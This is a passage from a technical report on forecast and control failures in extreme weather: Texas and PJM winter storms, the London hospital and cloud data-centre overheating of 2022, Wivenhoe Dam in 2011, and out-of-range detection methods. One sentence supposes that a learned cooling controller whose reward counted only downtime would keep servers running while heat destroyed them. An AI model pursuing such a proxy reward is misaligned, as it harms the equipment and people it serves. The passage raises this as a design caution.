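The emergency measures could also make the shortage worse. King and colleagues found 67 sites that supplied gas to power plants and also belonged to an ERCOT programme that pays customers to be cut off in an emergency. At least five of them later identified themselves to their utility as critical gas infrastructure. Switching off a gas compressor saves a few megawatts but may deprive a power plant of fuel. Any controller that sheds load, learned or not, would need data on such links, which meter readings alone don't provide.

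### Estimating extreme demand from simulated winters

The two climate scientists also asked how likely it was that the 67,000 MW scenario would be exceeded. Lee and Dessler (2022), in *The Impact of Neglecting Climate Change and Variability on ERCOT’s Forecasts*, worked as follows:

1. For each winter since the late 1990s, they fitted a curve relating the state's average temperature each day, weighted by population, to average load.
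2. They read off the load at a fixed temperature of 10.9 °C, which shows how much demand had grown for reasons other than weather. The steepness of the curve grew along with it, so they could estimate the curve for 2021.
3. They converted average daily load to the load in the peak hour. The result matched past winter peaks to within about 1,500 MW.
4. They fed in temperatures for 2016–2025 from 39 runs of a single climate model. The runs differ only in their starting conditions, so each is a different course that the weather could have taken in the same climate.

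In 19% of these simulated winters, demand exceeded 67,000 MW, although ERCOT had told the researchers that demand should exceed its extreme scenarios in 10% of years. In 1.5% of the winters, demand exceeded the roughly 83,000 MW that ERCOT could supply with every available plant working.

ERCOT's scenario failed mainly because it was based on a short record. Averaged over Texas, the coldest day of February 2021 was a 1-in-55-year event according to a reanalysis of past weather, and a 1-in-87-year event in the simulations. A ten-year record has about a 17% chance of including a 1-in-55-year event. Lee and Dessler recommend using climate ensembles rather than simply a longer record, because older winters come from a different climate.

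Their estimate of 82,000 MW for the storm is less certain than the 19% figure. It extends the temperature curve to days colder than any on which ERCOT had met all demand, and it will be too high if electric heaters were already running at full power. The 19% figure relies less on extrapolation, because demand reaches 67,000 MW at about the temperatures of 2011, which are in the data. Lee and Dessler could not work out why ERCOT's estimate was lower than theirs, because ERCOT's model and data are not public.

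According to Warnken and Olson (2026), in *NERC & ERCOT Reliability Assessments*, ERCOT now gives different weights to past weather years in its reliability studies to reflect more volatile weather. It also moves some winter-storm risk into January, since the recent severe storms happened to fall in December and February. This is a form of importance weighting, so it can't produce a winter colder than the coldest in the archive.

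### Forecasts that were too low in December 2022

The forecasting failure during Winter Storm Elliott is easier to establish because PJM met its demand, so its forecast can be compared with a metered peak. PJM had forecast 126,968 MW for 23 December 2022. Its report on the storm gives the actual peak as 136,010 MW, about 9,000 MW or 7% above the forecast. Press figures differ slightly and put the gap nearer 8%.

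MISO and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) also underestimated demand. MISO said that no past December day came close to this one, and SPP lacked historical data on such extreme wind chill. The temperatures in PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) support this emphasis on wind. The figures below are averages across PJM's region, weighted by electricity use, and the effective temperature accounts for wind.

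| Cold spell | Lowest air temperature | Lowest effective temperature | Peak load |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 (Elliott) | −16 °C | −22 °C | 136,010 MW |
| January 2025 | −15 °C | −18 °C | 143,700 MW |
| 16–21 January 2026 | −12 °C | −14 °C | 135,121 MW |
| 22–30 January 2026 (Fern) | −14 °C | −18 °C | 140,049 MW |

Elliott was barely colder than the January 2025 cold spell in air temperature, but about 4 °C colder with wind included. A model that relied mostly on air temperature would treat the two storms as nearly alike. The archive also had few or no examples of such cold and wind on the last working day before Christmas.

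The loads in the table also show how quickly such an archive goes out of date. A fairly ordinary cold spell in January 2026 produced almost the same peak as Elliott, although the effective temperature was about 8 °C higher. This is probably partly because Elliott fell on a holiday and partly because demand has grown since. Elliott therefore adds an example of extreme wind chill to the training data, but its recorded load is lower than the same weather would produce on an ordinary working day now.

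The larger problem was again power supply. On 24 December, about 47,000 MW of PJM's generating capacity was unavailable, roughly five times the previous day's forecast error. Across the eastern United States, unplanned outages reached 90,500 MW and utilities shed 5,400 MW of load, according to Power Magazine. Goggin attributes 63% of those outages to gas plants. ERCOT, which switched forecasting models during the storm, avoided load shedding despite record December demand of 74,525 MW.

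A better load forecast could not have repaired those plants, but it might have reduced the number that failed, because a plant that is already running copes with cold better than one that has to start in it. In a 2025 survey, PJM's plant owners reported about 9,000 MW of capacity that cannot start reliably between −12 °C and −7 °C, but only about 4,000 MW that cannot keep running. An operator who expects 127,000 MW of demand may leave the vulnerable plants off until it is too cold to start them reliably, whereas one who expects 136,000 MW has a reason to start them the day before.

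### Texas in January 2026

Winter Storm Fern reached Texas on 23 January 2026. ERCOT expected demand to peak at about 84,500 MW, above the winter record of 80,560 MW set the year before. The actual peak, on the morning of Monday 26 January, was a momentary 75,922 MW, according to *System Operations Update* (Woodfin, 2026), a presentation to ERCOT's board. Preliminary billing data put it at 75,572 MW. The forecast was therefore 8,600–8,900 MW too high, a gap that Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, rounded to about 10,000 MW. After the storm began, ERCOT cut its live projection of demand by 13%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* (2026).

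This error was in the safe direction. ERCOT declared no energy emergency, and because demand was low on Sunday evening, grid batteries still had plenty of charge for the Monday morning peak.

ERCOT has offered two kinds of explanation. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), published two days after the peak, names cloud cover, which kept parts of northern and coastal Texas slightly warmer than expected, and the closure of schools and businesses. Woodfin's presentation in February kept the closures but put more weight on large customers that had cut their use. It estimated these reductions:

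| Customers | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|
| Oil and gas sites | 4,200 MW |
| Cryptocurrency miners | 4,100 MW |
| Steel mills | 420 MW |
| Other data centres | 170 MW |
| Hydrogen and synthetic fuel plants | 75 MW |
| Total | 8,965 MW |

With these reductions added back, ERCOT (2026) put the Monday peak at 84,558 MW, which is within 58 MW of the forecast.

### How well the explanations fit

The weather can explain only a small part of the gap. On the fitted ERCOT curve used earlier, load falls by about 2,200 MW per degree of warming at −7 °C, roughly the average temperature that ERCOT gave for the 2026 peak. The whole state would have had to be 4 °C warmer than forecast to lower demand by 8,900 MW. If half of the state's demand was in areas 1 °C warmer than forecast, demand would be about 1,100 MW lower.

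Customer behaviour explains the gap much better, but the match is suspiciously close. If reductions by large customers account for the entire gap, they leave none of it for the clouds and closures to explain, though ERCOT says both also lowered demand. Suppose that clouds lowered demand by 1,100 MW and closures by 2,000 MW. Without these effects and the customer reductions, demand would have reached almost 87,700 MW, and the forecast would have been about 3,100 MW too low for the conditions it assumed. Alternatively, ERCOT's estimates of the reductions may be too high. ERCOT has no estimate for the closures, so outsiders can't tell which is true.

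The estimates also depend on how much power each site would have used in a storm if it had not cut back, which no meter records. Independent evidence is consistent with them but patchier. Nieboer, in the newsletter *as the ice melts*, reported that about 3,000 MW of load in West Texas, a centre of the oil industry, dropped off as power prices rose. Wood Mackenzie's sensors recorded some cryptocurrency miners cutting back throughout the storm, while some data centres in Virginia ran steadily despite soaring prices. ERCOT's figures show a similar split, with miners cutting 24 times as much as other data centres. News reports that credit "data centres" in general with rescuing the grid are therefore misleading.

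Even with these doubts, large customers are the only explanation on the list big enough to account for most of the gap.

Whether the forecast was wrong depends on what it was meant to predict. Woodfin notes that the 84,500 MW figure assumed no response from customers, and it may have been an excellent estimate of demand without that response. ERCOT's main load forecast does not explicitly model how miners react to prices, but it is trained on past loads, which already include some of their reactions. It therefore predicts something between the demand customers would have at normal prices and the load the meters will show.

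### Why the miners' response is a concept shift

Cryptocurrency mines in Texas create a concept shift for a load model whose inputs are temperature, hour and day of the week. Before the mines, −7 °C on a Monday morning implied a certain load. Now the load for those same inputs is about 4,000 MW lower when power is expensive than when it is cheap.

Adding the price to the inputs would help. A mine loses money by running when power costs more than the mine earns from using it, so its response to price may be fairly stable. The remaining problem would be covariate shift, since few past days were both this cold and this expensive. But unlike the temperature, the price depends on the forecast. A high load forecast raises day-ahead prices, high prices lead miners to switch off, and the forecast then turns out too high. If operators instead expected miners to switch off and scheduled less power,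 prices during the storm would change again, and the miners' response might change too.

Most of what ERCOT knew about miners came from summers. Texas charges large customers for transmission according to their use at the four monthly peaks from June to September, which gives them a strong incentive to switch off then. In its long-term forecast, ERCOT (2025) assumes that large flexible customers, most of them miners, drop to 50% of their use in the summer hours of highest demand, and to 15% when demand minus wind and solar output peaks. The summer forecasts in ERCOT (2026) differ by 3,100–3,300 MW depending on whether they include this response. Butler's presentation on ERCOT's machine-learning forecast for these customers, *Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*, lists the difference between seasons among the lessons learned. The transmission charge gives miners no reason to switch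 off in January, so a model trained mainly on summers could easily have predicted that they would keep running through Fern.

Oil and gas sites may have stopped for other reasons. They began cutting back overnight from Friday to Saturday and stayed at a reduced level throughout the storm. If frozen wells and icy roads stopped them, they will probably stop again at the same temperature, and a weather model can learn that pattern. If they stopped because of the price, they may not stop at that temperature next time.

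If ERCOT adds Fern's meter readings to its archive and retrains its model with no other changes, the model will learn that a severe freeze produces about 75,000 MW of demand. In the next freeze, the miners may keep running because cryptocurrency is worth more or new batteries hold power prices down. The forecast would then be about 4,100 MW too low for that reason alone. If the oil and gas sites also kept running, it would be about 8,300 MW too low, close to PJM's error in Elliott.

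A safer approach is to train the weather model on load with the reductions added back, and to forecast the reductions separately. ERCOT already has part of what it needs. Since June 2025, its control room has used a separate forecast of the miners' demand to judge whether it will have enough energy. That forecast does not cover oil and gas sites, which cut slightly more than the miners did.

### PJM's overestimate in the same storm

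PJM also expected a record during Fern. On 22 January it forecast a peak of 147,347 MW for 27 January, against a winter record of 143,700 MW. It started from that record and added about 2,000 MW for growth in demand and about 2,000 MW because the forecast effective temperature was 2 °F lower. Demand peaked at 140,049 MW on 29 January.

The weather forecast caused most of PJM's error. Effective temperatures on the 27th were 6 °F (3.3 °C) higher than forecast. PJM equates 2 °F with about 2,000 MW of demand, so the temperature error accounts for about 6,000 MW of the 7,000 to 10,000 MW gap. PJM and ERCOT therefore made errors of similar size and in the same direction during the same storm, but for largely different reasons. The temperature errors persisted all week, even in day-ahead forecasts. On 27 January PJM expected demand of 148,000 MW on Friday the 30th, according to PA Environment Daily's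 *PJM Continues Cold Weather Operations, Projects Breaking Winter Peak Demand Record* (2026). Two days later it had lowered that forecast to about 142,000 MW, according to Reuters' *Demand at largest US electric grid hovers near winter record* (2026).

PJM attributes part of the remaining forecast error to closed buildings. It has to publish the day-ahead forecast by 1 pm, but schools don't announce closures until between about 10 pm and 5 am, and demand peaks between 7 and 9 am. PJM also receives no closure data in a common format, and has found it hard to estimate how closures affect demand in megawatts. Remote work has made closures more common, so older storms are a poor guide to their effect.

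Winter Storm Fern set a ten-day load record in PJM, though not a single-hour one. Load averaged 125,573 MW over the ten days, 5.6% more than in any earlier ten-day period, according to *Winter Storm Fern*, a presentation by PJM's independent market monitor (Romero Luna, 2026). Testing a model only on peak hours would miss this kind of extreme, which drains oil tanks and wears out equipment even when no single morning is exceptional.

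The cold spell also shows that day-ahead error can be the wrong error to measure. Gas suppliers sell fuel for the weekend as a package, so PJM had to decide by 9 am on Friday 23 January which gas plants would run until Tuesday morning. It therefore had to plan for Tuesday's peak using a forecast made four days ahead. PJM scheduled many plants early, and the utility Mon Power has challenged that decision before the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urges FERC to dismiss Mon Power ‘fishing expedition’*.

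Scheduling plants cautiously was expensive for PJM, which paid them $805 million over the ten days on top of their market revenue to cover their costs. The forecast was only one reason for these payments, because PJM would have scheduled plants early anyway to guard against fuel shortages and failed starts. Romero Luna credits early scheduling with cutting fuel-related outages from about 9,500 MW at the peak of Elliott to about 1,600 MW in Fern. The spare capacity may have helped neighbours too, as PJM sold MISO up to 3,000 MW of emergency power on 24 January. Miller (2026), in *Winter Storm Fern's Impacts on Power Markets*, points out that grid operators often have an incentive to overestimate demand. Overestimating is reasonable when a shortage is so much worse than a surplus, but it means a published forecast may include a safety margin as well as a model's best guess.

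PJM's monthly average again obscures the larger errors on difficult days. Smith and Kimmel report an average hourly error of 1.73% for January 2026. Enverus, which sells a competing forecast, calculated that PJM's day-ahead error was 3.89% from 26 to 30 January. If the two figures are comparable, the error on the other 26 days averaged only about 1.3%. Enverus reports an error of 1.83% for its own forecast over the same five days. Enverus could choose which week to advertise, but its result suggests that PJM could have avoided some of its error even a day ahead.

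PJM's load model had run too low at the start of the winter, which makes it harder to correct than a model that always ran too high in the cold. In mid-December 2025, temperatures were lower than forecast, and PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) lists load modelling for the season's first cold event among the challenges.

### The federal review of September 2026

FERC and NERC, which have reviewed the grid's performance after each recent winter of severe storms, published their *System Performance Review of the Winter 2026 Arctic Cold Period* in September 2026. FERC said the grid had performed well, with plant outages about as large as in January 2025 and an improvement on earlier storms. It credited better preparation, early scheduling of plants and federal emergency orders. NERC's president, Jim Robb, was more cautious, saying that several problems together had "brought the system close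 to the edge".

The review calls for more work to improve load forecasting, add gas infrastructure, and coordinate the gas and electricity industries better. A general correction for cold weather won't fix the forecasts. If a developer had raised every cold-weather forecast by 7% to correct PJM's underestimate during Elliott in 2022, PJM's overestimate during Fern in 2026 would have been far worse.

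The remedies depend on the source of the error. To account for wind chill, PJM and its neighbours can now use data from Winter Storm Elliott. For temperature errors like those of January 2026, running the load model on each member of an ensemble forecast would show how much a predicted load record depends on the coldest outcomes. In Texas, forecasters need to know in advance which large customers will switch off and at what price. Errors from school closures are the hardest to fix with a better model, because at 1 pm most superintendents have not yet decided whether to close.

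## Cooling plants and dams pushed past their design conditions

Fixed rules and human staff ran the London cooling plants that failed in July 2022 and the dam above Brisbane that made large releases during the January 2011 flood, so neither case shows how a learned controller would behave. Google has used a learned controller for data-centre cooling, but its report on the London failure does not mention one. The cases do show what happens when a plant or dam operates outside the conditions it was designed for. A controller can only choose among the actions physically available to it, so it can't get cooling from a unit that has shut down or send water down a river that is already full.

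### Why cooling fails suddenly

An air conditioner carries heat from a room to a condenser outside, where fans blow air over hot coils. The coils shed heat roughly in proportion to how much hotter they are than the air. If a unit's coils must be at 50 °C to shed its full load in 32 °C air, they must reach 58 °C to shed the same load in 40 °C air. The refrigerant's pressure rises with its temperature, and a switch stops the unit to protect it if the pressure reaches a set limit. The room then loses all of that unit's cooling at once, and the remaining units have to work harder in the same hot air.

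### Two hospital data centres on 19 July 2022

London reached 40 °C on 19 July 2022. The heat caused both data centres at the hospital trust Guy's and St Thomas' to fail, along with the 371 IT systems that depended on them. The trust's review (2023) is the most detailed account of how the heat affected computers.

According to the maintenance contractor, the cooling units at Guy's were designed for 32 °C but could run above it for short periods. They had shown no evidence of difficulty at 37 °C in 2018 or 38 °C in 2019. The condensers at St Thomas' were rated for 45 °C, but they were placed where they drew in some of their own exhaust, so the air reaching them could be hotter than forecast. One unit there had tripped in an earlier heat wave. Staff therefore prepared to hose down the condensers at St Thomas' but made no such plan for Guy's, where the cooling failed first.

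| Time | Guy's | St Thomas' |
|---|---|---|
| 11:29 | First high-temperature alert, at 26 °C | |
| 12:18 | First cooling unit trips | |
| 12:50 | Cooling fails, in a cluster of 17 trips over 40 minutes | |
| 13:30 | | Staff start hosing the condensers, after trouble connecting the hose |
| 13:34 | Staff start shutting down computers | |
| 14:10 | An engineer starts cooling the condensers | |
| 14:12 | | One compressor trips |
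| 14:16 | Room reaches 50.3 °C | Room reaches 36.2 °C |
| 14:22 | | Disks start to fail |
| 17:20 | Room back to normal | Room back to normal |

Automatic switches stopped the cooling units and sensors sent alerts, but staff did the hosing and the controlled shutdown by hand. Alerts did not always reach the right people quickly. At 13:06 the contractor Atos received an automatic message that one shelf of equipment had reached 43 °C, but it did not email the trust about it until 27 minutes later.

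The failure would have been hard to predict from past performance. On 18 July, with 37 °C outside, the room at St Thomas' peaked at 26.5 °C. The next day it was three degrees hotter outside and almost ten degrees hotter in the room. A model fitted to the trust's records would have had several examples of Guy's running above its design temperature and no examples of it failing under those conditions. The equipment had also aged since the earlier heat waves, and a request for £195,000 to replace the cooling at Guy's was still under internal review.

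The cooling was repaired within hours, but recovering the data took weeks. Guy's was running again by 09:15 the next morning. At St Thomas' the storage system suffered permanent damage, although the room never exceeded the manufacturer's limit of 40 °C. The review could not separate the effects of heat, very dry air and old equipment. Electronic prescribing returned on 29 July. By the time the trust closed the incident on 21 September, it also covered an unrelated cyberattack. The review identified one case of moderate harm, in which a patient could not receive a transplant when organs became available.

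### Google and Oracle on the same afternoon

Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022) describes a more deliberate shutdown. Engineers received an alert about two cooling systems at 2:33 pm London time. At 4:06 pm Google stopped 42% of the region's low-priority virtual machines, partly to reduce the heat. Customers rent these machines knowing that Google may stop them. At 6:05 pm engineers switched off the data centre to prevent damage and a longer outage.

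They had repaired the cooling by 10:13 pm, about four hours later, but the last affected services returned only after 35 hours. Human error made the disruption worse. Early in the incident, Google redirected internal traffic away from all three of its London zones instead of only the faulty one, and did not correct this until 8:35 pm.

Oracle's outage lasted from 1 pm until 11 am the next day. IT Brew's *Google and Oracle's London data centers fry in heat wave* (2022) reports that cooling units failed when forced to operate beyond their limits, which triggered a protective shutdown. Only "a subset of cooling infrastructure" had a problem, according to the Oracle statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2022), but this disrupted networking, storage and computing.

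Once the cooling had failed, shutting down computers was probably the best action left. A learned controller would need permission to do this, and a reward that did not simply count every hour of downtime as a loss. Otherwise, it would learn to keep the servers running while the heat destroyed them.

### Keeping water or keeping space

Wivenhoe Dam uses the same reservoir to store drinking water for Brisbane and to protect the city from floods, so more space for one leaves less for the other. *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision* (Ford and Gardner, 2021) reports that the lake holds 1,165 million m³ for water supply up to a level of 67 m. The next 8.7 m can hold another 1,180 million m³, which operators keep empty for floods. Above 75.7 m, sections of embankment called fuse plugs start to wash away by design, and the operators lose control of the release.

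Releasing water before a storm makes room for floodwater, but if the storm misses, the city loses part of its water supply. The space gained can also be small compared with an extreme flood. In January 2011, inflow peaked at 11,561 m³ a second. At that rate, releasing a tenth of the water supply would have made room for less than three hours of inflow.

The operating manual set out four strategies, which engineers chose between mainly by the predicted lake level:

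| Strategy | When it applied | Main aim | Flow limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Lake above 67.25 m | Keep rural bridges open | 1,900 m³/s |
| W2 | Lake above 68.5 m, river below damaging flows | Move from rural to urban protection | 3,500 m³/s at Lowood |
| W3 | Lake above 68.5 m, river above damaging flows | Protect the city | 4,000 m³/s at Moggill |
| W4 | Lake above 74 m | Protect the dam | None |

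### Forecasts and releases in January 2011

*The optimisation study of the operation of Wivenhoe dam* notes that the manual required engineers to consider the best available rainfall forecasts. The manual also barred them from opening the gates for flood control until the lake passed 67.25 m. On 2 January they closed the gates when the lake was at 67.1 m and the forecast was for at most 10 mm of rain over four days. The next day the forecast was for up to 150 mm over three days, but the lake was still below 67.25 m.

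The engineers began releases on 7 January, after waiting for a flood peak to pass on a tributary below the dam. On the morning of 9 January, the forecast was for 40–60 mm of rain over the next 24 hours, but more than 140 mm fell. That afternoon the engineers expected the lake level to stay below 72.5 m. By 9 pm, a model run that included forecast rain gave a peak of 75.11 m.

Early on 10 January a city official warned that flows the manual treated as safe would flood homes, and the engineers paused the gate openings for about five hours. They moved to W4 the next morning and were releasing 7,464 m³ a second by that evening. The lake peaked at 74.97 m, 73 cm below the first fuse plug, and the river at Moggill peaked at about 10,700 m³ a second.

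Better decisions could have reduced the flood but not prevented it. Using simulations, expert witnesses estimated that the tributaries below the dam alone would have produced a peak flow of about 5,800 m³ a second. With the best sequence of releases the engineers could have chosen on the information they had, the river would still have reached about 8,300 m³ a second.

### The inquiry and the two judgments

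The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry concluded that the engineers had breached the manual on 8 and 9 January. According to the case study *Wivenhoe Dam (Australia, 2011)*, the inquiry also found that the official report on the flood reconstructed the strategies the engineers should have used rather than the ones they had in mind at the time. Yet the inquiry's own consultant judged the dam's flood mitigation near optimal. The inquiry recommended that the state's Crime and Misconduct Commission investigate three of the engineers, and that commission cleared them in August 2012.

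The manual's contradictory instructions were part of the trouble. By 8 January the dam was releasing 940 m³ a second, more than the natural peaks of 530 and 770 at the two river gauges, so the written description of W2 would have required the engineers to cut releases while the lake was rising. The flowchart for choosing a strategy omitted that condition. Nobody had noticed the conflict before this flood, the dam's first real test. The confusion would also affect any controller trained on the records, because the strategy logged for a given hour may not be the one the engineers used to set the gates.

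In *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), the Supreme Court of New South Wales found the engineers negligent. It held that the manual required them to use rainfall forecasts to choose strategies and guide releases, and that they had not done so. In 2021 the state's Court of Appeal overturned the ruling against Seqwater, the dam's owner and the only defendant that had not settled.

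The courts disagreed partly about the law. The trial judge asked whether the engineers had taken reasonable care, but the appeal judges applied a Queensland provision that makes public authorities harder to hold liable. Crown Law's *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)* explains that an authority is liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly consider it reasonable.

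The judges also disagreed about what "predicted lake level" meant. The trial judge calculated it as if the dam would release nothing, while the appeal judges included releases. Releasing 1,400 m³ a second for four days removes about 480 million m³, or roughly 3.5 m of lake level. A lake that would reach 76 m with the gates closed would then peak near 72.5 m, which calls for W3 instead of W4. Designers of a learned controller have to settle the same question, because a forecast of the lake's level depends on what the controller will do.

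The appeal judges accepted that the conditions forecast on 7 January supported a move to W2 or W3, but did not accept that every competent engineer would have made it. The court did reject Seqwater's ground of appeal about weather forecasts, according to Maurice Blackburn, the flood victims' solicitors. In April 2022 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, the legal journal Hearsay reported.

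### Forecast-informed operation in California

At Lake Mendocino in northern California, the old rules required operators to release water to restore flood space regardless of the forecast. The US Army Corps of Engineers and its partners have been testing forecast-informed reservoir operations (FIRO), which lets operators keep some water in the flood space while the forecast is dry, as long as they can release it before a large storm arrives.

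Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues compared the old rules with four forecast-based ones in *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (2020). The Corps allowed real trials from the 2019 water year onward. In the following year, the third driest in a 127-year record, forecast-informed reservoir operations (FIRO) increased storage by 19%, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025). The extra water probably kept the lake from running dry in October 2021. Sonoma Water's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations* reports no increase in downstream flooding over seven years of trials.

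In October 2025 the lake became the first with FIRO in its Corps operating manual. Russian River Flood Control's *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025) says Corps staff keep full control. Operators may use five-day forecasts of river flow to hold up to 11,650 acre-feet (14 million m³) in the flood space, about a quarter of its capacity. If a forecast misses a storm completely, the lake therefore has at most 14 million m³ less room for the water than under the old rules.

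Operators need a five-day forecast because they take two days to release the extra water, which then takes one to three days to flow past the flood-prone town of Guerneville (Talbot and Yeates, 2026, *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*). A reservoir with smaller outlets or a longer river below it would need a longer forecast. Forecasts of heavy rain are also less reliable in the central and southeastern United States, where thunderstorms and tropical weather bring much of it, than on the West Coast. Under Corps policy since 2016, operators may use forecasts for planning but are to base releases on observed conditions "to the extent practicable".

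FIRO provides evidence about forecasts that people use as advice. The National Weather Service supplies the flow forecasts, Sonoma Water runs a range of possible outcomes through a decision tool and recommends releases, and Corps staff decide. The trials also provide little evidence about record floods. Lake Mendocino's largest reported gains came from saving water in dry spells. A record storm would test whether the forecast gave enough warning to release the extra stored water.

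### How one stress removes the backup

Engineers protect critical systems with spares, but a spare helps much less if the same stress weakens it too. St Thomas' stored data on groups of 20–22 disks, each able to survive the loss of two. If every disk in a group of 22 had an independent 1% chance of failing in some period, the group would have about a 1 in 750 chance of losing three or more. If heat and age raised each disk's chance to 10%, the group's chance would rise to 38%, almost 300 times as high. These figures only illustrate the effect, because the trust's review did not find group size to be a material cause of the failure.

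The trust had the same problem on a larger scale. Its two data centres backed each other up but stood less than two miles apart. When Guy's overheated, staff planned to move its services to St Thomas', whose storage was also failing that afternoon. The remote monitoring for St Thomas' ran on the storage network that failed, and the recovery instructions were on one of the damaged servers.

Google's spare cooling units also failed together in the heat. An old rule for placing data had put some copies in storage clusters that depended on a single data centre, so customers could not read those files when that data centre went down. Shared dependencies can also cause failures without extreme weather. In July 2026 an electrical fault on the Dutch grid knocked out cooling at another Google site, and the company had to power down equipment there (W.Media, *Electrical fault knocked out Google Cloud's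 Netherlands zone*). The interruption lasted almost 15 hours (Google Cloud, 2026).

Wivenhoe Dam relied on the river below it to carry away the water it released. The storm that filled the lake also filled the tributaries that join the river before Brisbane, so the river had no spare capacity when operators most needed to release water. Similarly, California lost electricity imports in August 2020 because neighbouring states were also hot.

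Developers who train a controller on difficult failures, as in the grid experiments with a learned attacker, can make the main system and its backup fail together in some runs. They can also look for backups that do not have to work during the event. The trust's overnight copy of the St Thomas' storage was one such backup. It dated from 18 July, the day before the failure, and limited the possible data loss there to about a day's changes.

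## Detecting conditions outside the training range

A controller's operating envelope is the set of conditions in which engineers have shown that it works and allow it to act. Someone must define this envelope before a detector can warn that the controller has left it. Engineers have long set such limits for physical equipment, and their methods are a starting point for learned models.

### How engineers set an operating envelope

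For heating and cooling equipment, the usual limit is a design temperature. Engineers often take the outdoor temperature that local weather exceeds in 0.4% of hours, about 35 hours a year, and choose a plant that can carry its full load up to that temperature. Equipment can keep running above this limit, as the cooling units at Guy's did in two heat waves before they failed in 2022. Design temperatures are based on past weather, so they rely on stationarity as much as a learned model does.

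Grid planners work with planning cases instead. A planning case is a simulated grid with a specified load, set of power plants and set of lines, which planners test by removing components. In June 2023 FERC told NERC to write a standard for such tests in extreme heat and cold. The result, TPL-008-1, is set out in NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*. It requires planners to take these steps at least once every five years:

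1. Planners in the same zone agree on one heat event and one cold event, using at least 40 years of temperature data. Each event must be among the zone's 20 most extreme, ranked by the three-day average of daily highs or lows.
2. They model the future grid under each event, adjusting load, plant output, lines and imports for the temperature. They also build a variant of each case with different generation, load or imports.
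3. They simulate the intact grid, the loss of one component, and certain double losses, such as two circuits on the same towers.
4. If the main case fails while the grid is intact or after a single loss, they must write a plan to correct it. For the variants and the double losses, they only have to consider possible actions.

FERC approved the standard in February 2025, but little of it is in force yet. *Reliability Standard TPL-008-1* (Kang, 2025), from ERCOT, gives the timetable. Planners have had to divide up the responsibilities since April 2026. The rules on choosing events and building cases apply from April 2028, and those on running the simulations and correcting failures apply from April 2030. ERCOT plans to finish its first study by December 2029.

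The choice of events is fairly lenient. Twenty events in 40 years is one every two years, so planners could comply by testing weather that is only moderately rare, and the list cannot include a future record. The temperature data may be five years old when planners choose the events, and the study can then remain in use for up to five more years. The standard's strength is that it tests combinations of problems. As Kang points out, the cases include simultaneous plant and line outages and the capacity that equipment loses in the heat, all of which a design temperature leaves out.

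The standard's requirements don't mention learned models, but a developer could run a load model or a controller through the same benchmark events and record the conditions in which it stops working. This would document its operating range, at least for temperature.

A simpler approach is to set an upper and lower limit for each input. *Causal Feature Selection for Weather-Driven Residential Load Forecasting* (2025) identified unusual weather by comparing each city's temperature and precipitation with the 5th and 95th percentiles of about five years of hourly records. In an unchanged climate, 10% of hours would fall outside the temperature limits, so this method detects uncommon weather rather than weather absent from the model's training data. Separate limits also can't detect a new combination of ordinary values.

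### Distance from past weather

One way to check combinations is to look for the most similar day in the archive. If xⱼ is tomorrow's value of input j, xᵢⱼ its value on past day i, and σⱼ its usual variability, the distance to the nearest past day is

d(x) = minimum over i of √( Σⱼ ((xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)/σⱼ)² )

Suppose temperature usually varies by 4 °C and wind speed by 10 km/h, and tomorrow will be 6 °C colder and 5 km/h windier than its closest match. The distance is √(1.5² + 0.5²), or about 1.6. To judge whether that is large, an engineer can compute the same distance for every past day and see how many exceed 1.6. Each past day's match should come from a different year. Otherwise most days will match another day of the same cold spell, the typical distance will look too small, and the detector will raise too many alarms.

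Operators can easily understand this method. MISO reasoned in a similar way after Winter Storm Elliott, when it found no comparable December day. However, one similar day in the training data is enough to prevent an alert, even though a single example among thousands may have had almost no effect on the model's training. The distance also becomes less useful as inputs are added, because every day then differs from every other in some respect.

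Some systems base their forecasts on similar past cases, so a large distance from those cases is a direct warning. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) describes a flood-forecasting system built on a library of past floods. Its developers apply extrapolation rules to floods outside the library's range, but say that such a method cannot be fully trusted there and call the problem unsolved.

The Mahalanobis distance compares a new day with the whole archive instead of with one day, and accounts for how the inputs normally vary together. If μ is the average of the past inputs and Σ their covariance matrix, then

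D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Take temperature and relative humidity on summer afternoons, which tend to move in opposite directions. Suppose their correlation ρ is −0.8, and tomorrow both will be two standard deviations above average. For two standardised inputs z₁ and z₂, the formula becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − ρ²) = (4 + 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 40

If the inputs follow a normal distribution, D² exceeds 9.2 on only 1% of days, so a D² of 40 is far outside the archive. Yet each input reaches +2 on about 2% of days and would not cause concern on its own. If the correlation were +0.8, the same two values would give a D² of only 4.4.

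The formula treats the archive as a single cloud shaped like an ellipse. Real weather data often form a curved cloud or several separate ones, and the empty space inside the curve or between the clouds can be close to the overall average. A day that falls there gets a small distance even though the archive has no similar days. Fitting a separate mean and covariance for each season reduces the problem. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists two other weaknesses of the Mahalanobis distance. It often misses unfamiliar cases that lie just outside the familiar ones, and it works less well with many variables because their correlations are hard to estimate. The building controller that Jang and colleagues trained has 20 inputs, which means estimating 210 variances and covariances.

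Engineers have used the Mahalanobis distance on power equipment to limit an optimiser's choices as well as to raise alarms. *Domain-Informed Operation Excellence of Gas Turbine System with Machine Learning* (2025) describes an optimiser that uses a neural network to find the best settings for a gas turbine. The researchers trained the network on output up to 380 MW, then asked the optimiser for settings at 385, 390 and 395 MW, and held back the real data above 380 MW for comparison. A limit on the Mahalanobis distance stopped the optimiser from choosing settings that broke the normal relations between variables. A learned controller could use the same kind of limit to rule out unfamiliar actions.

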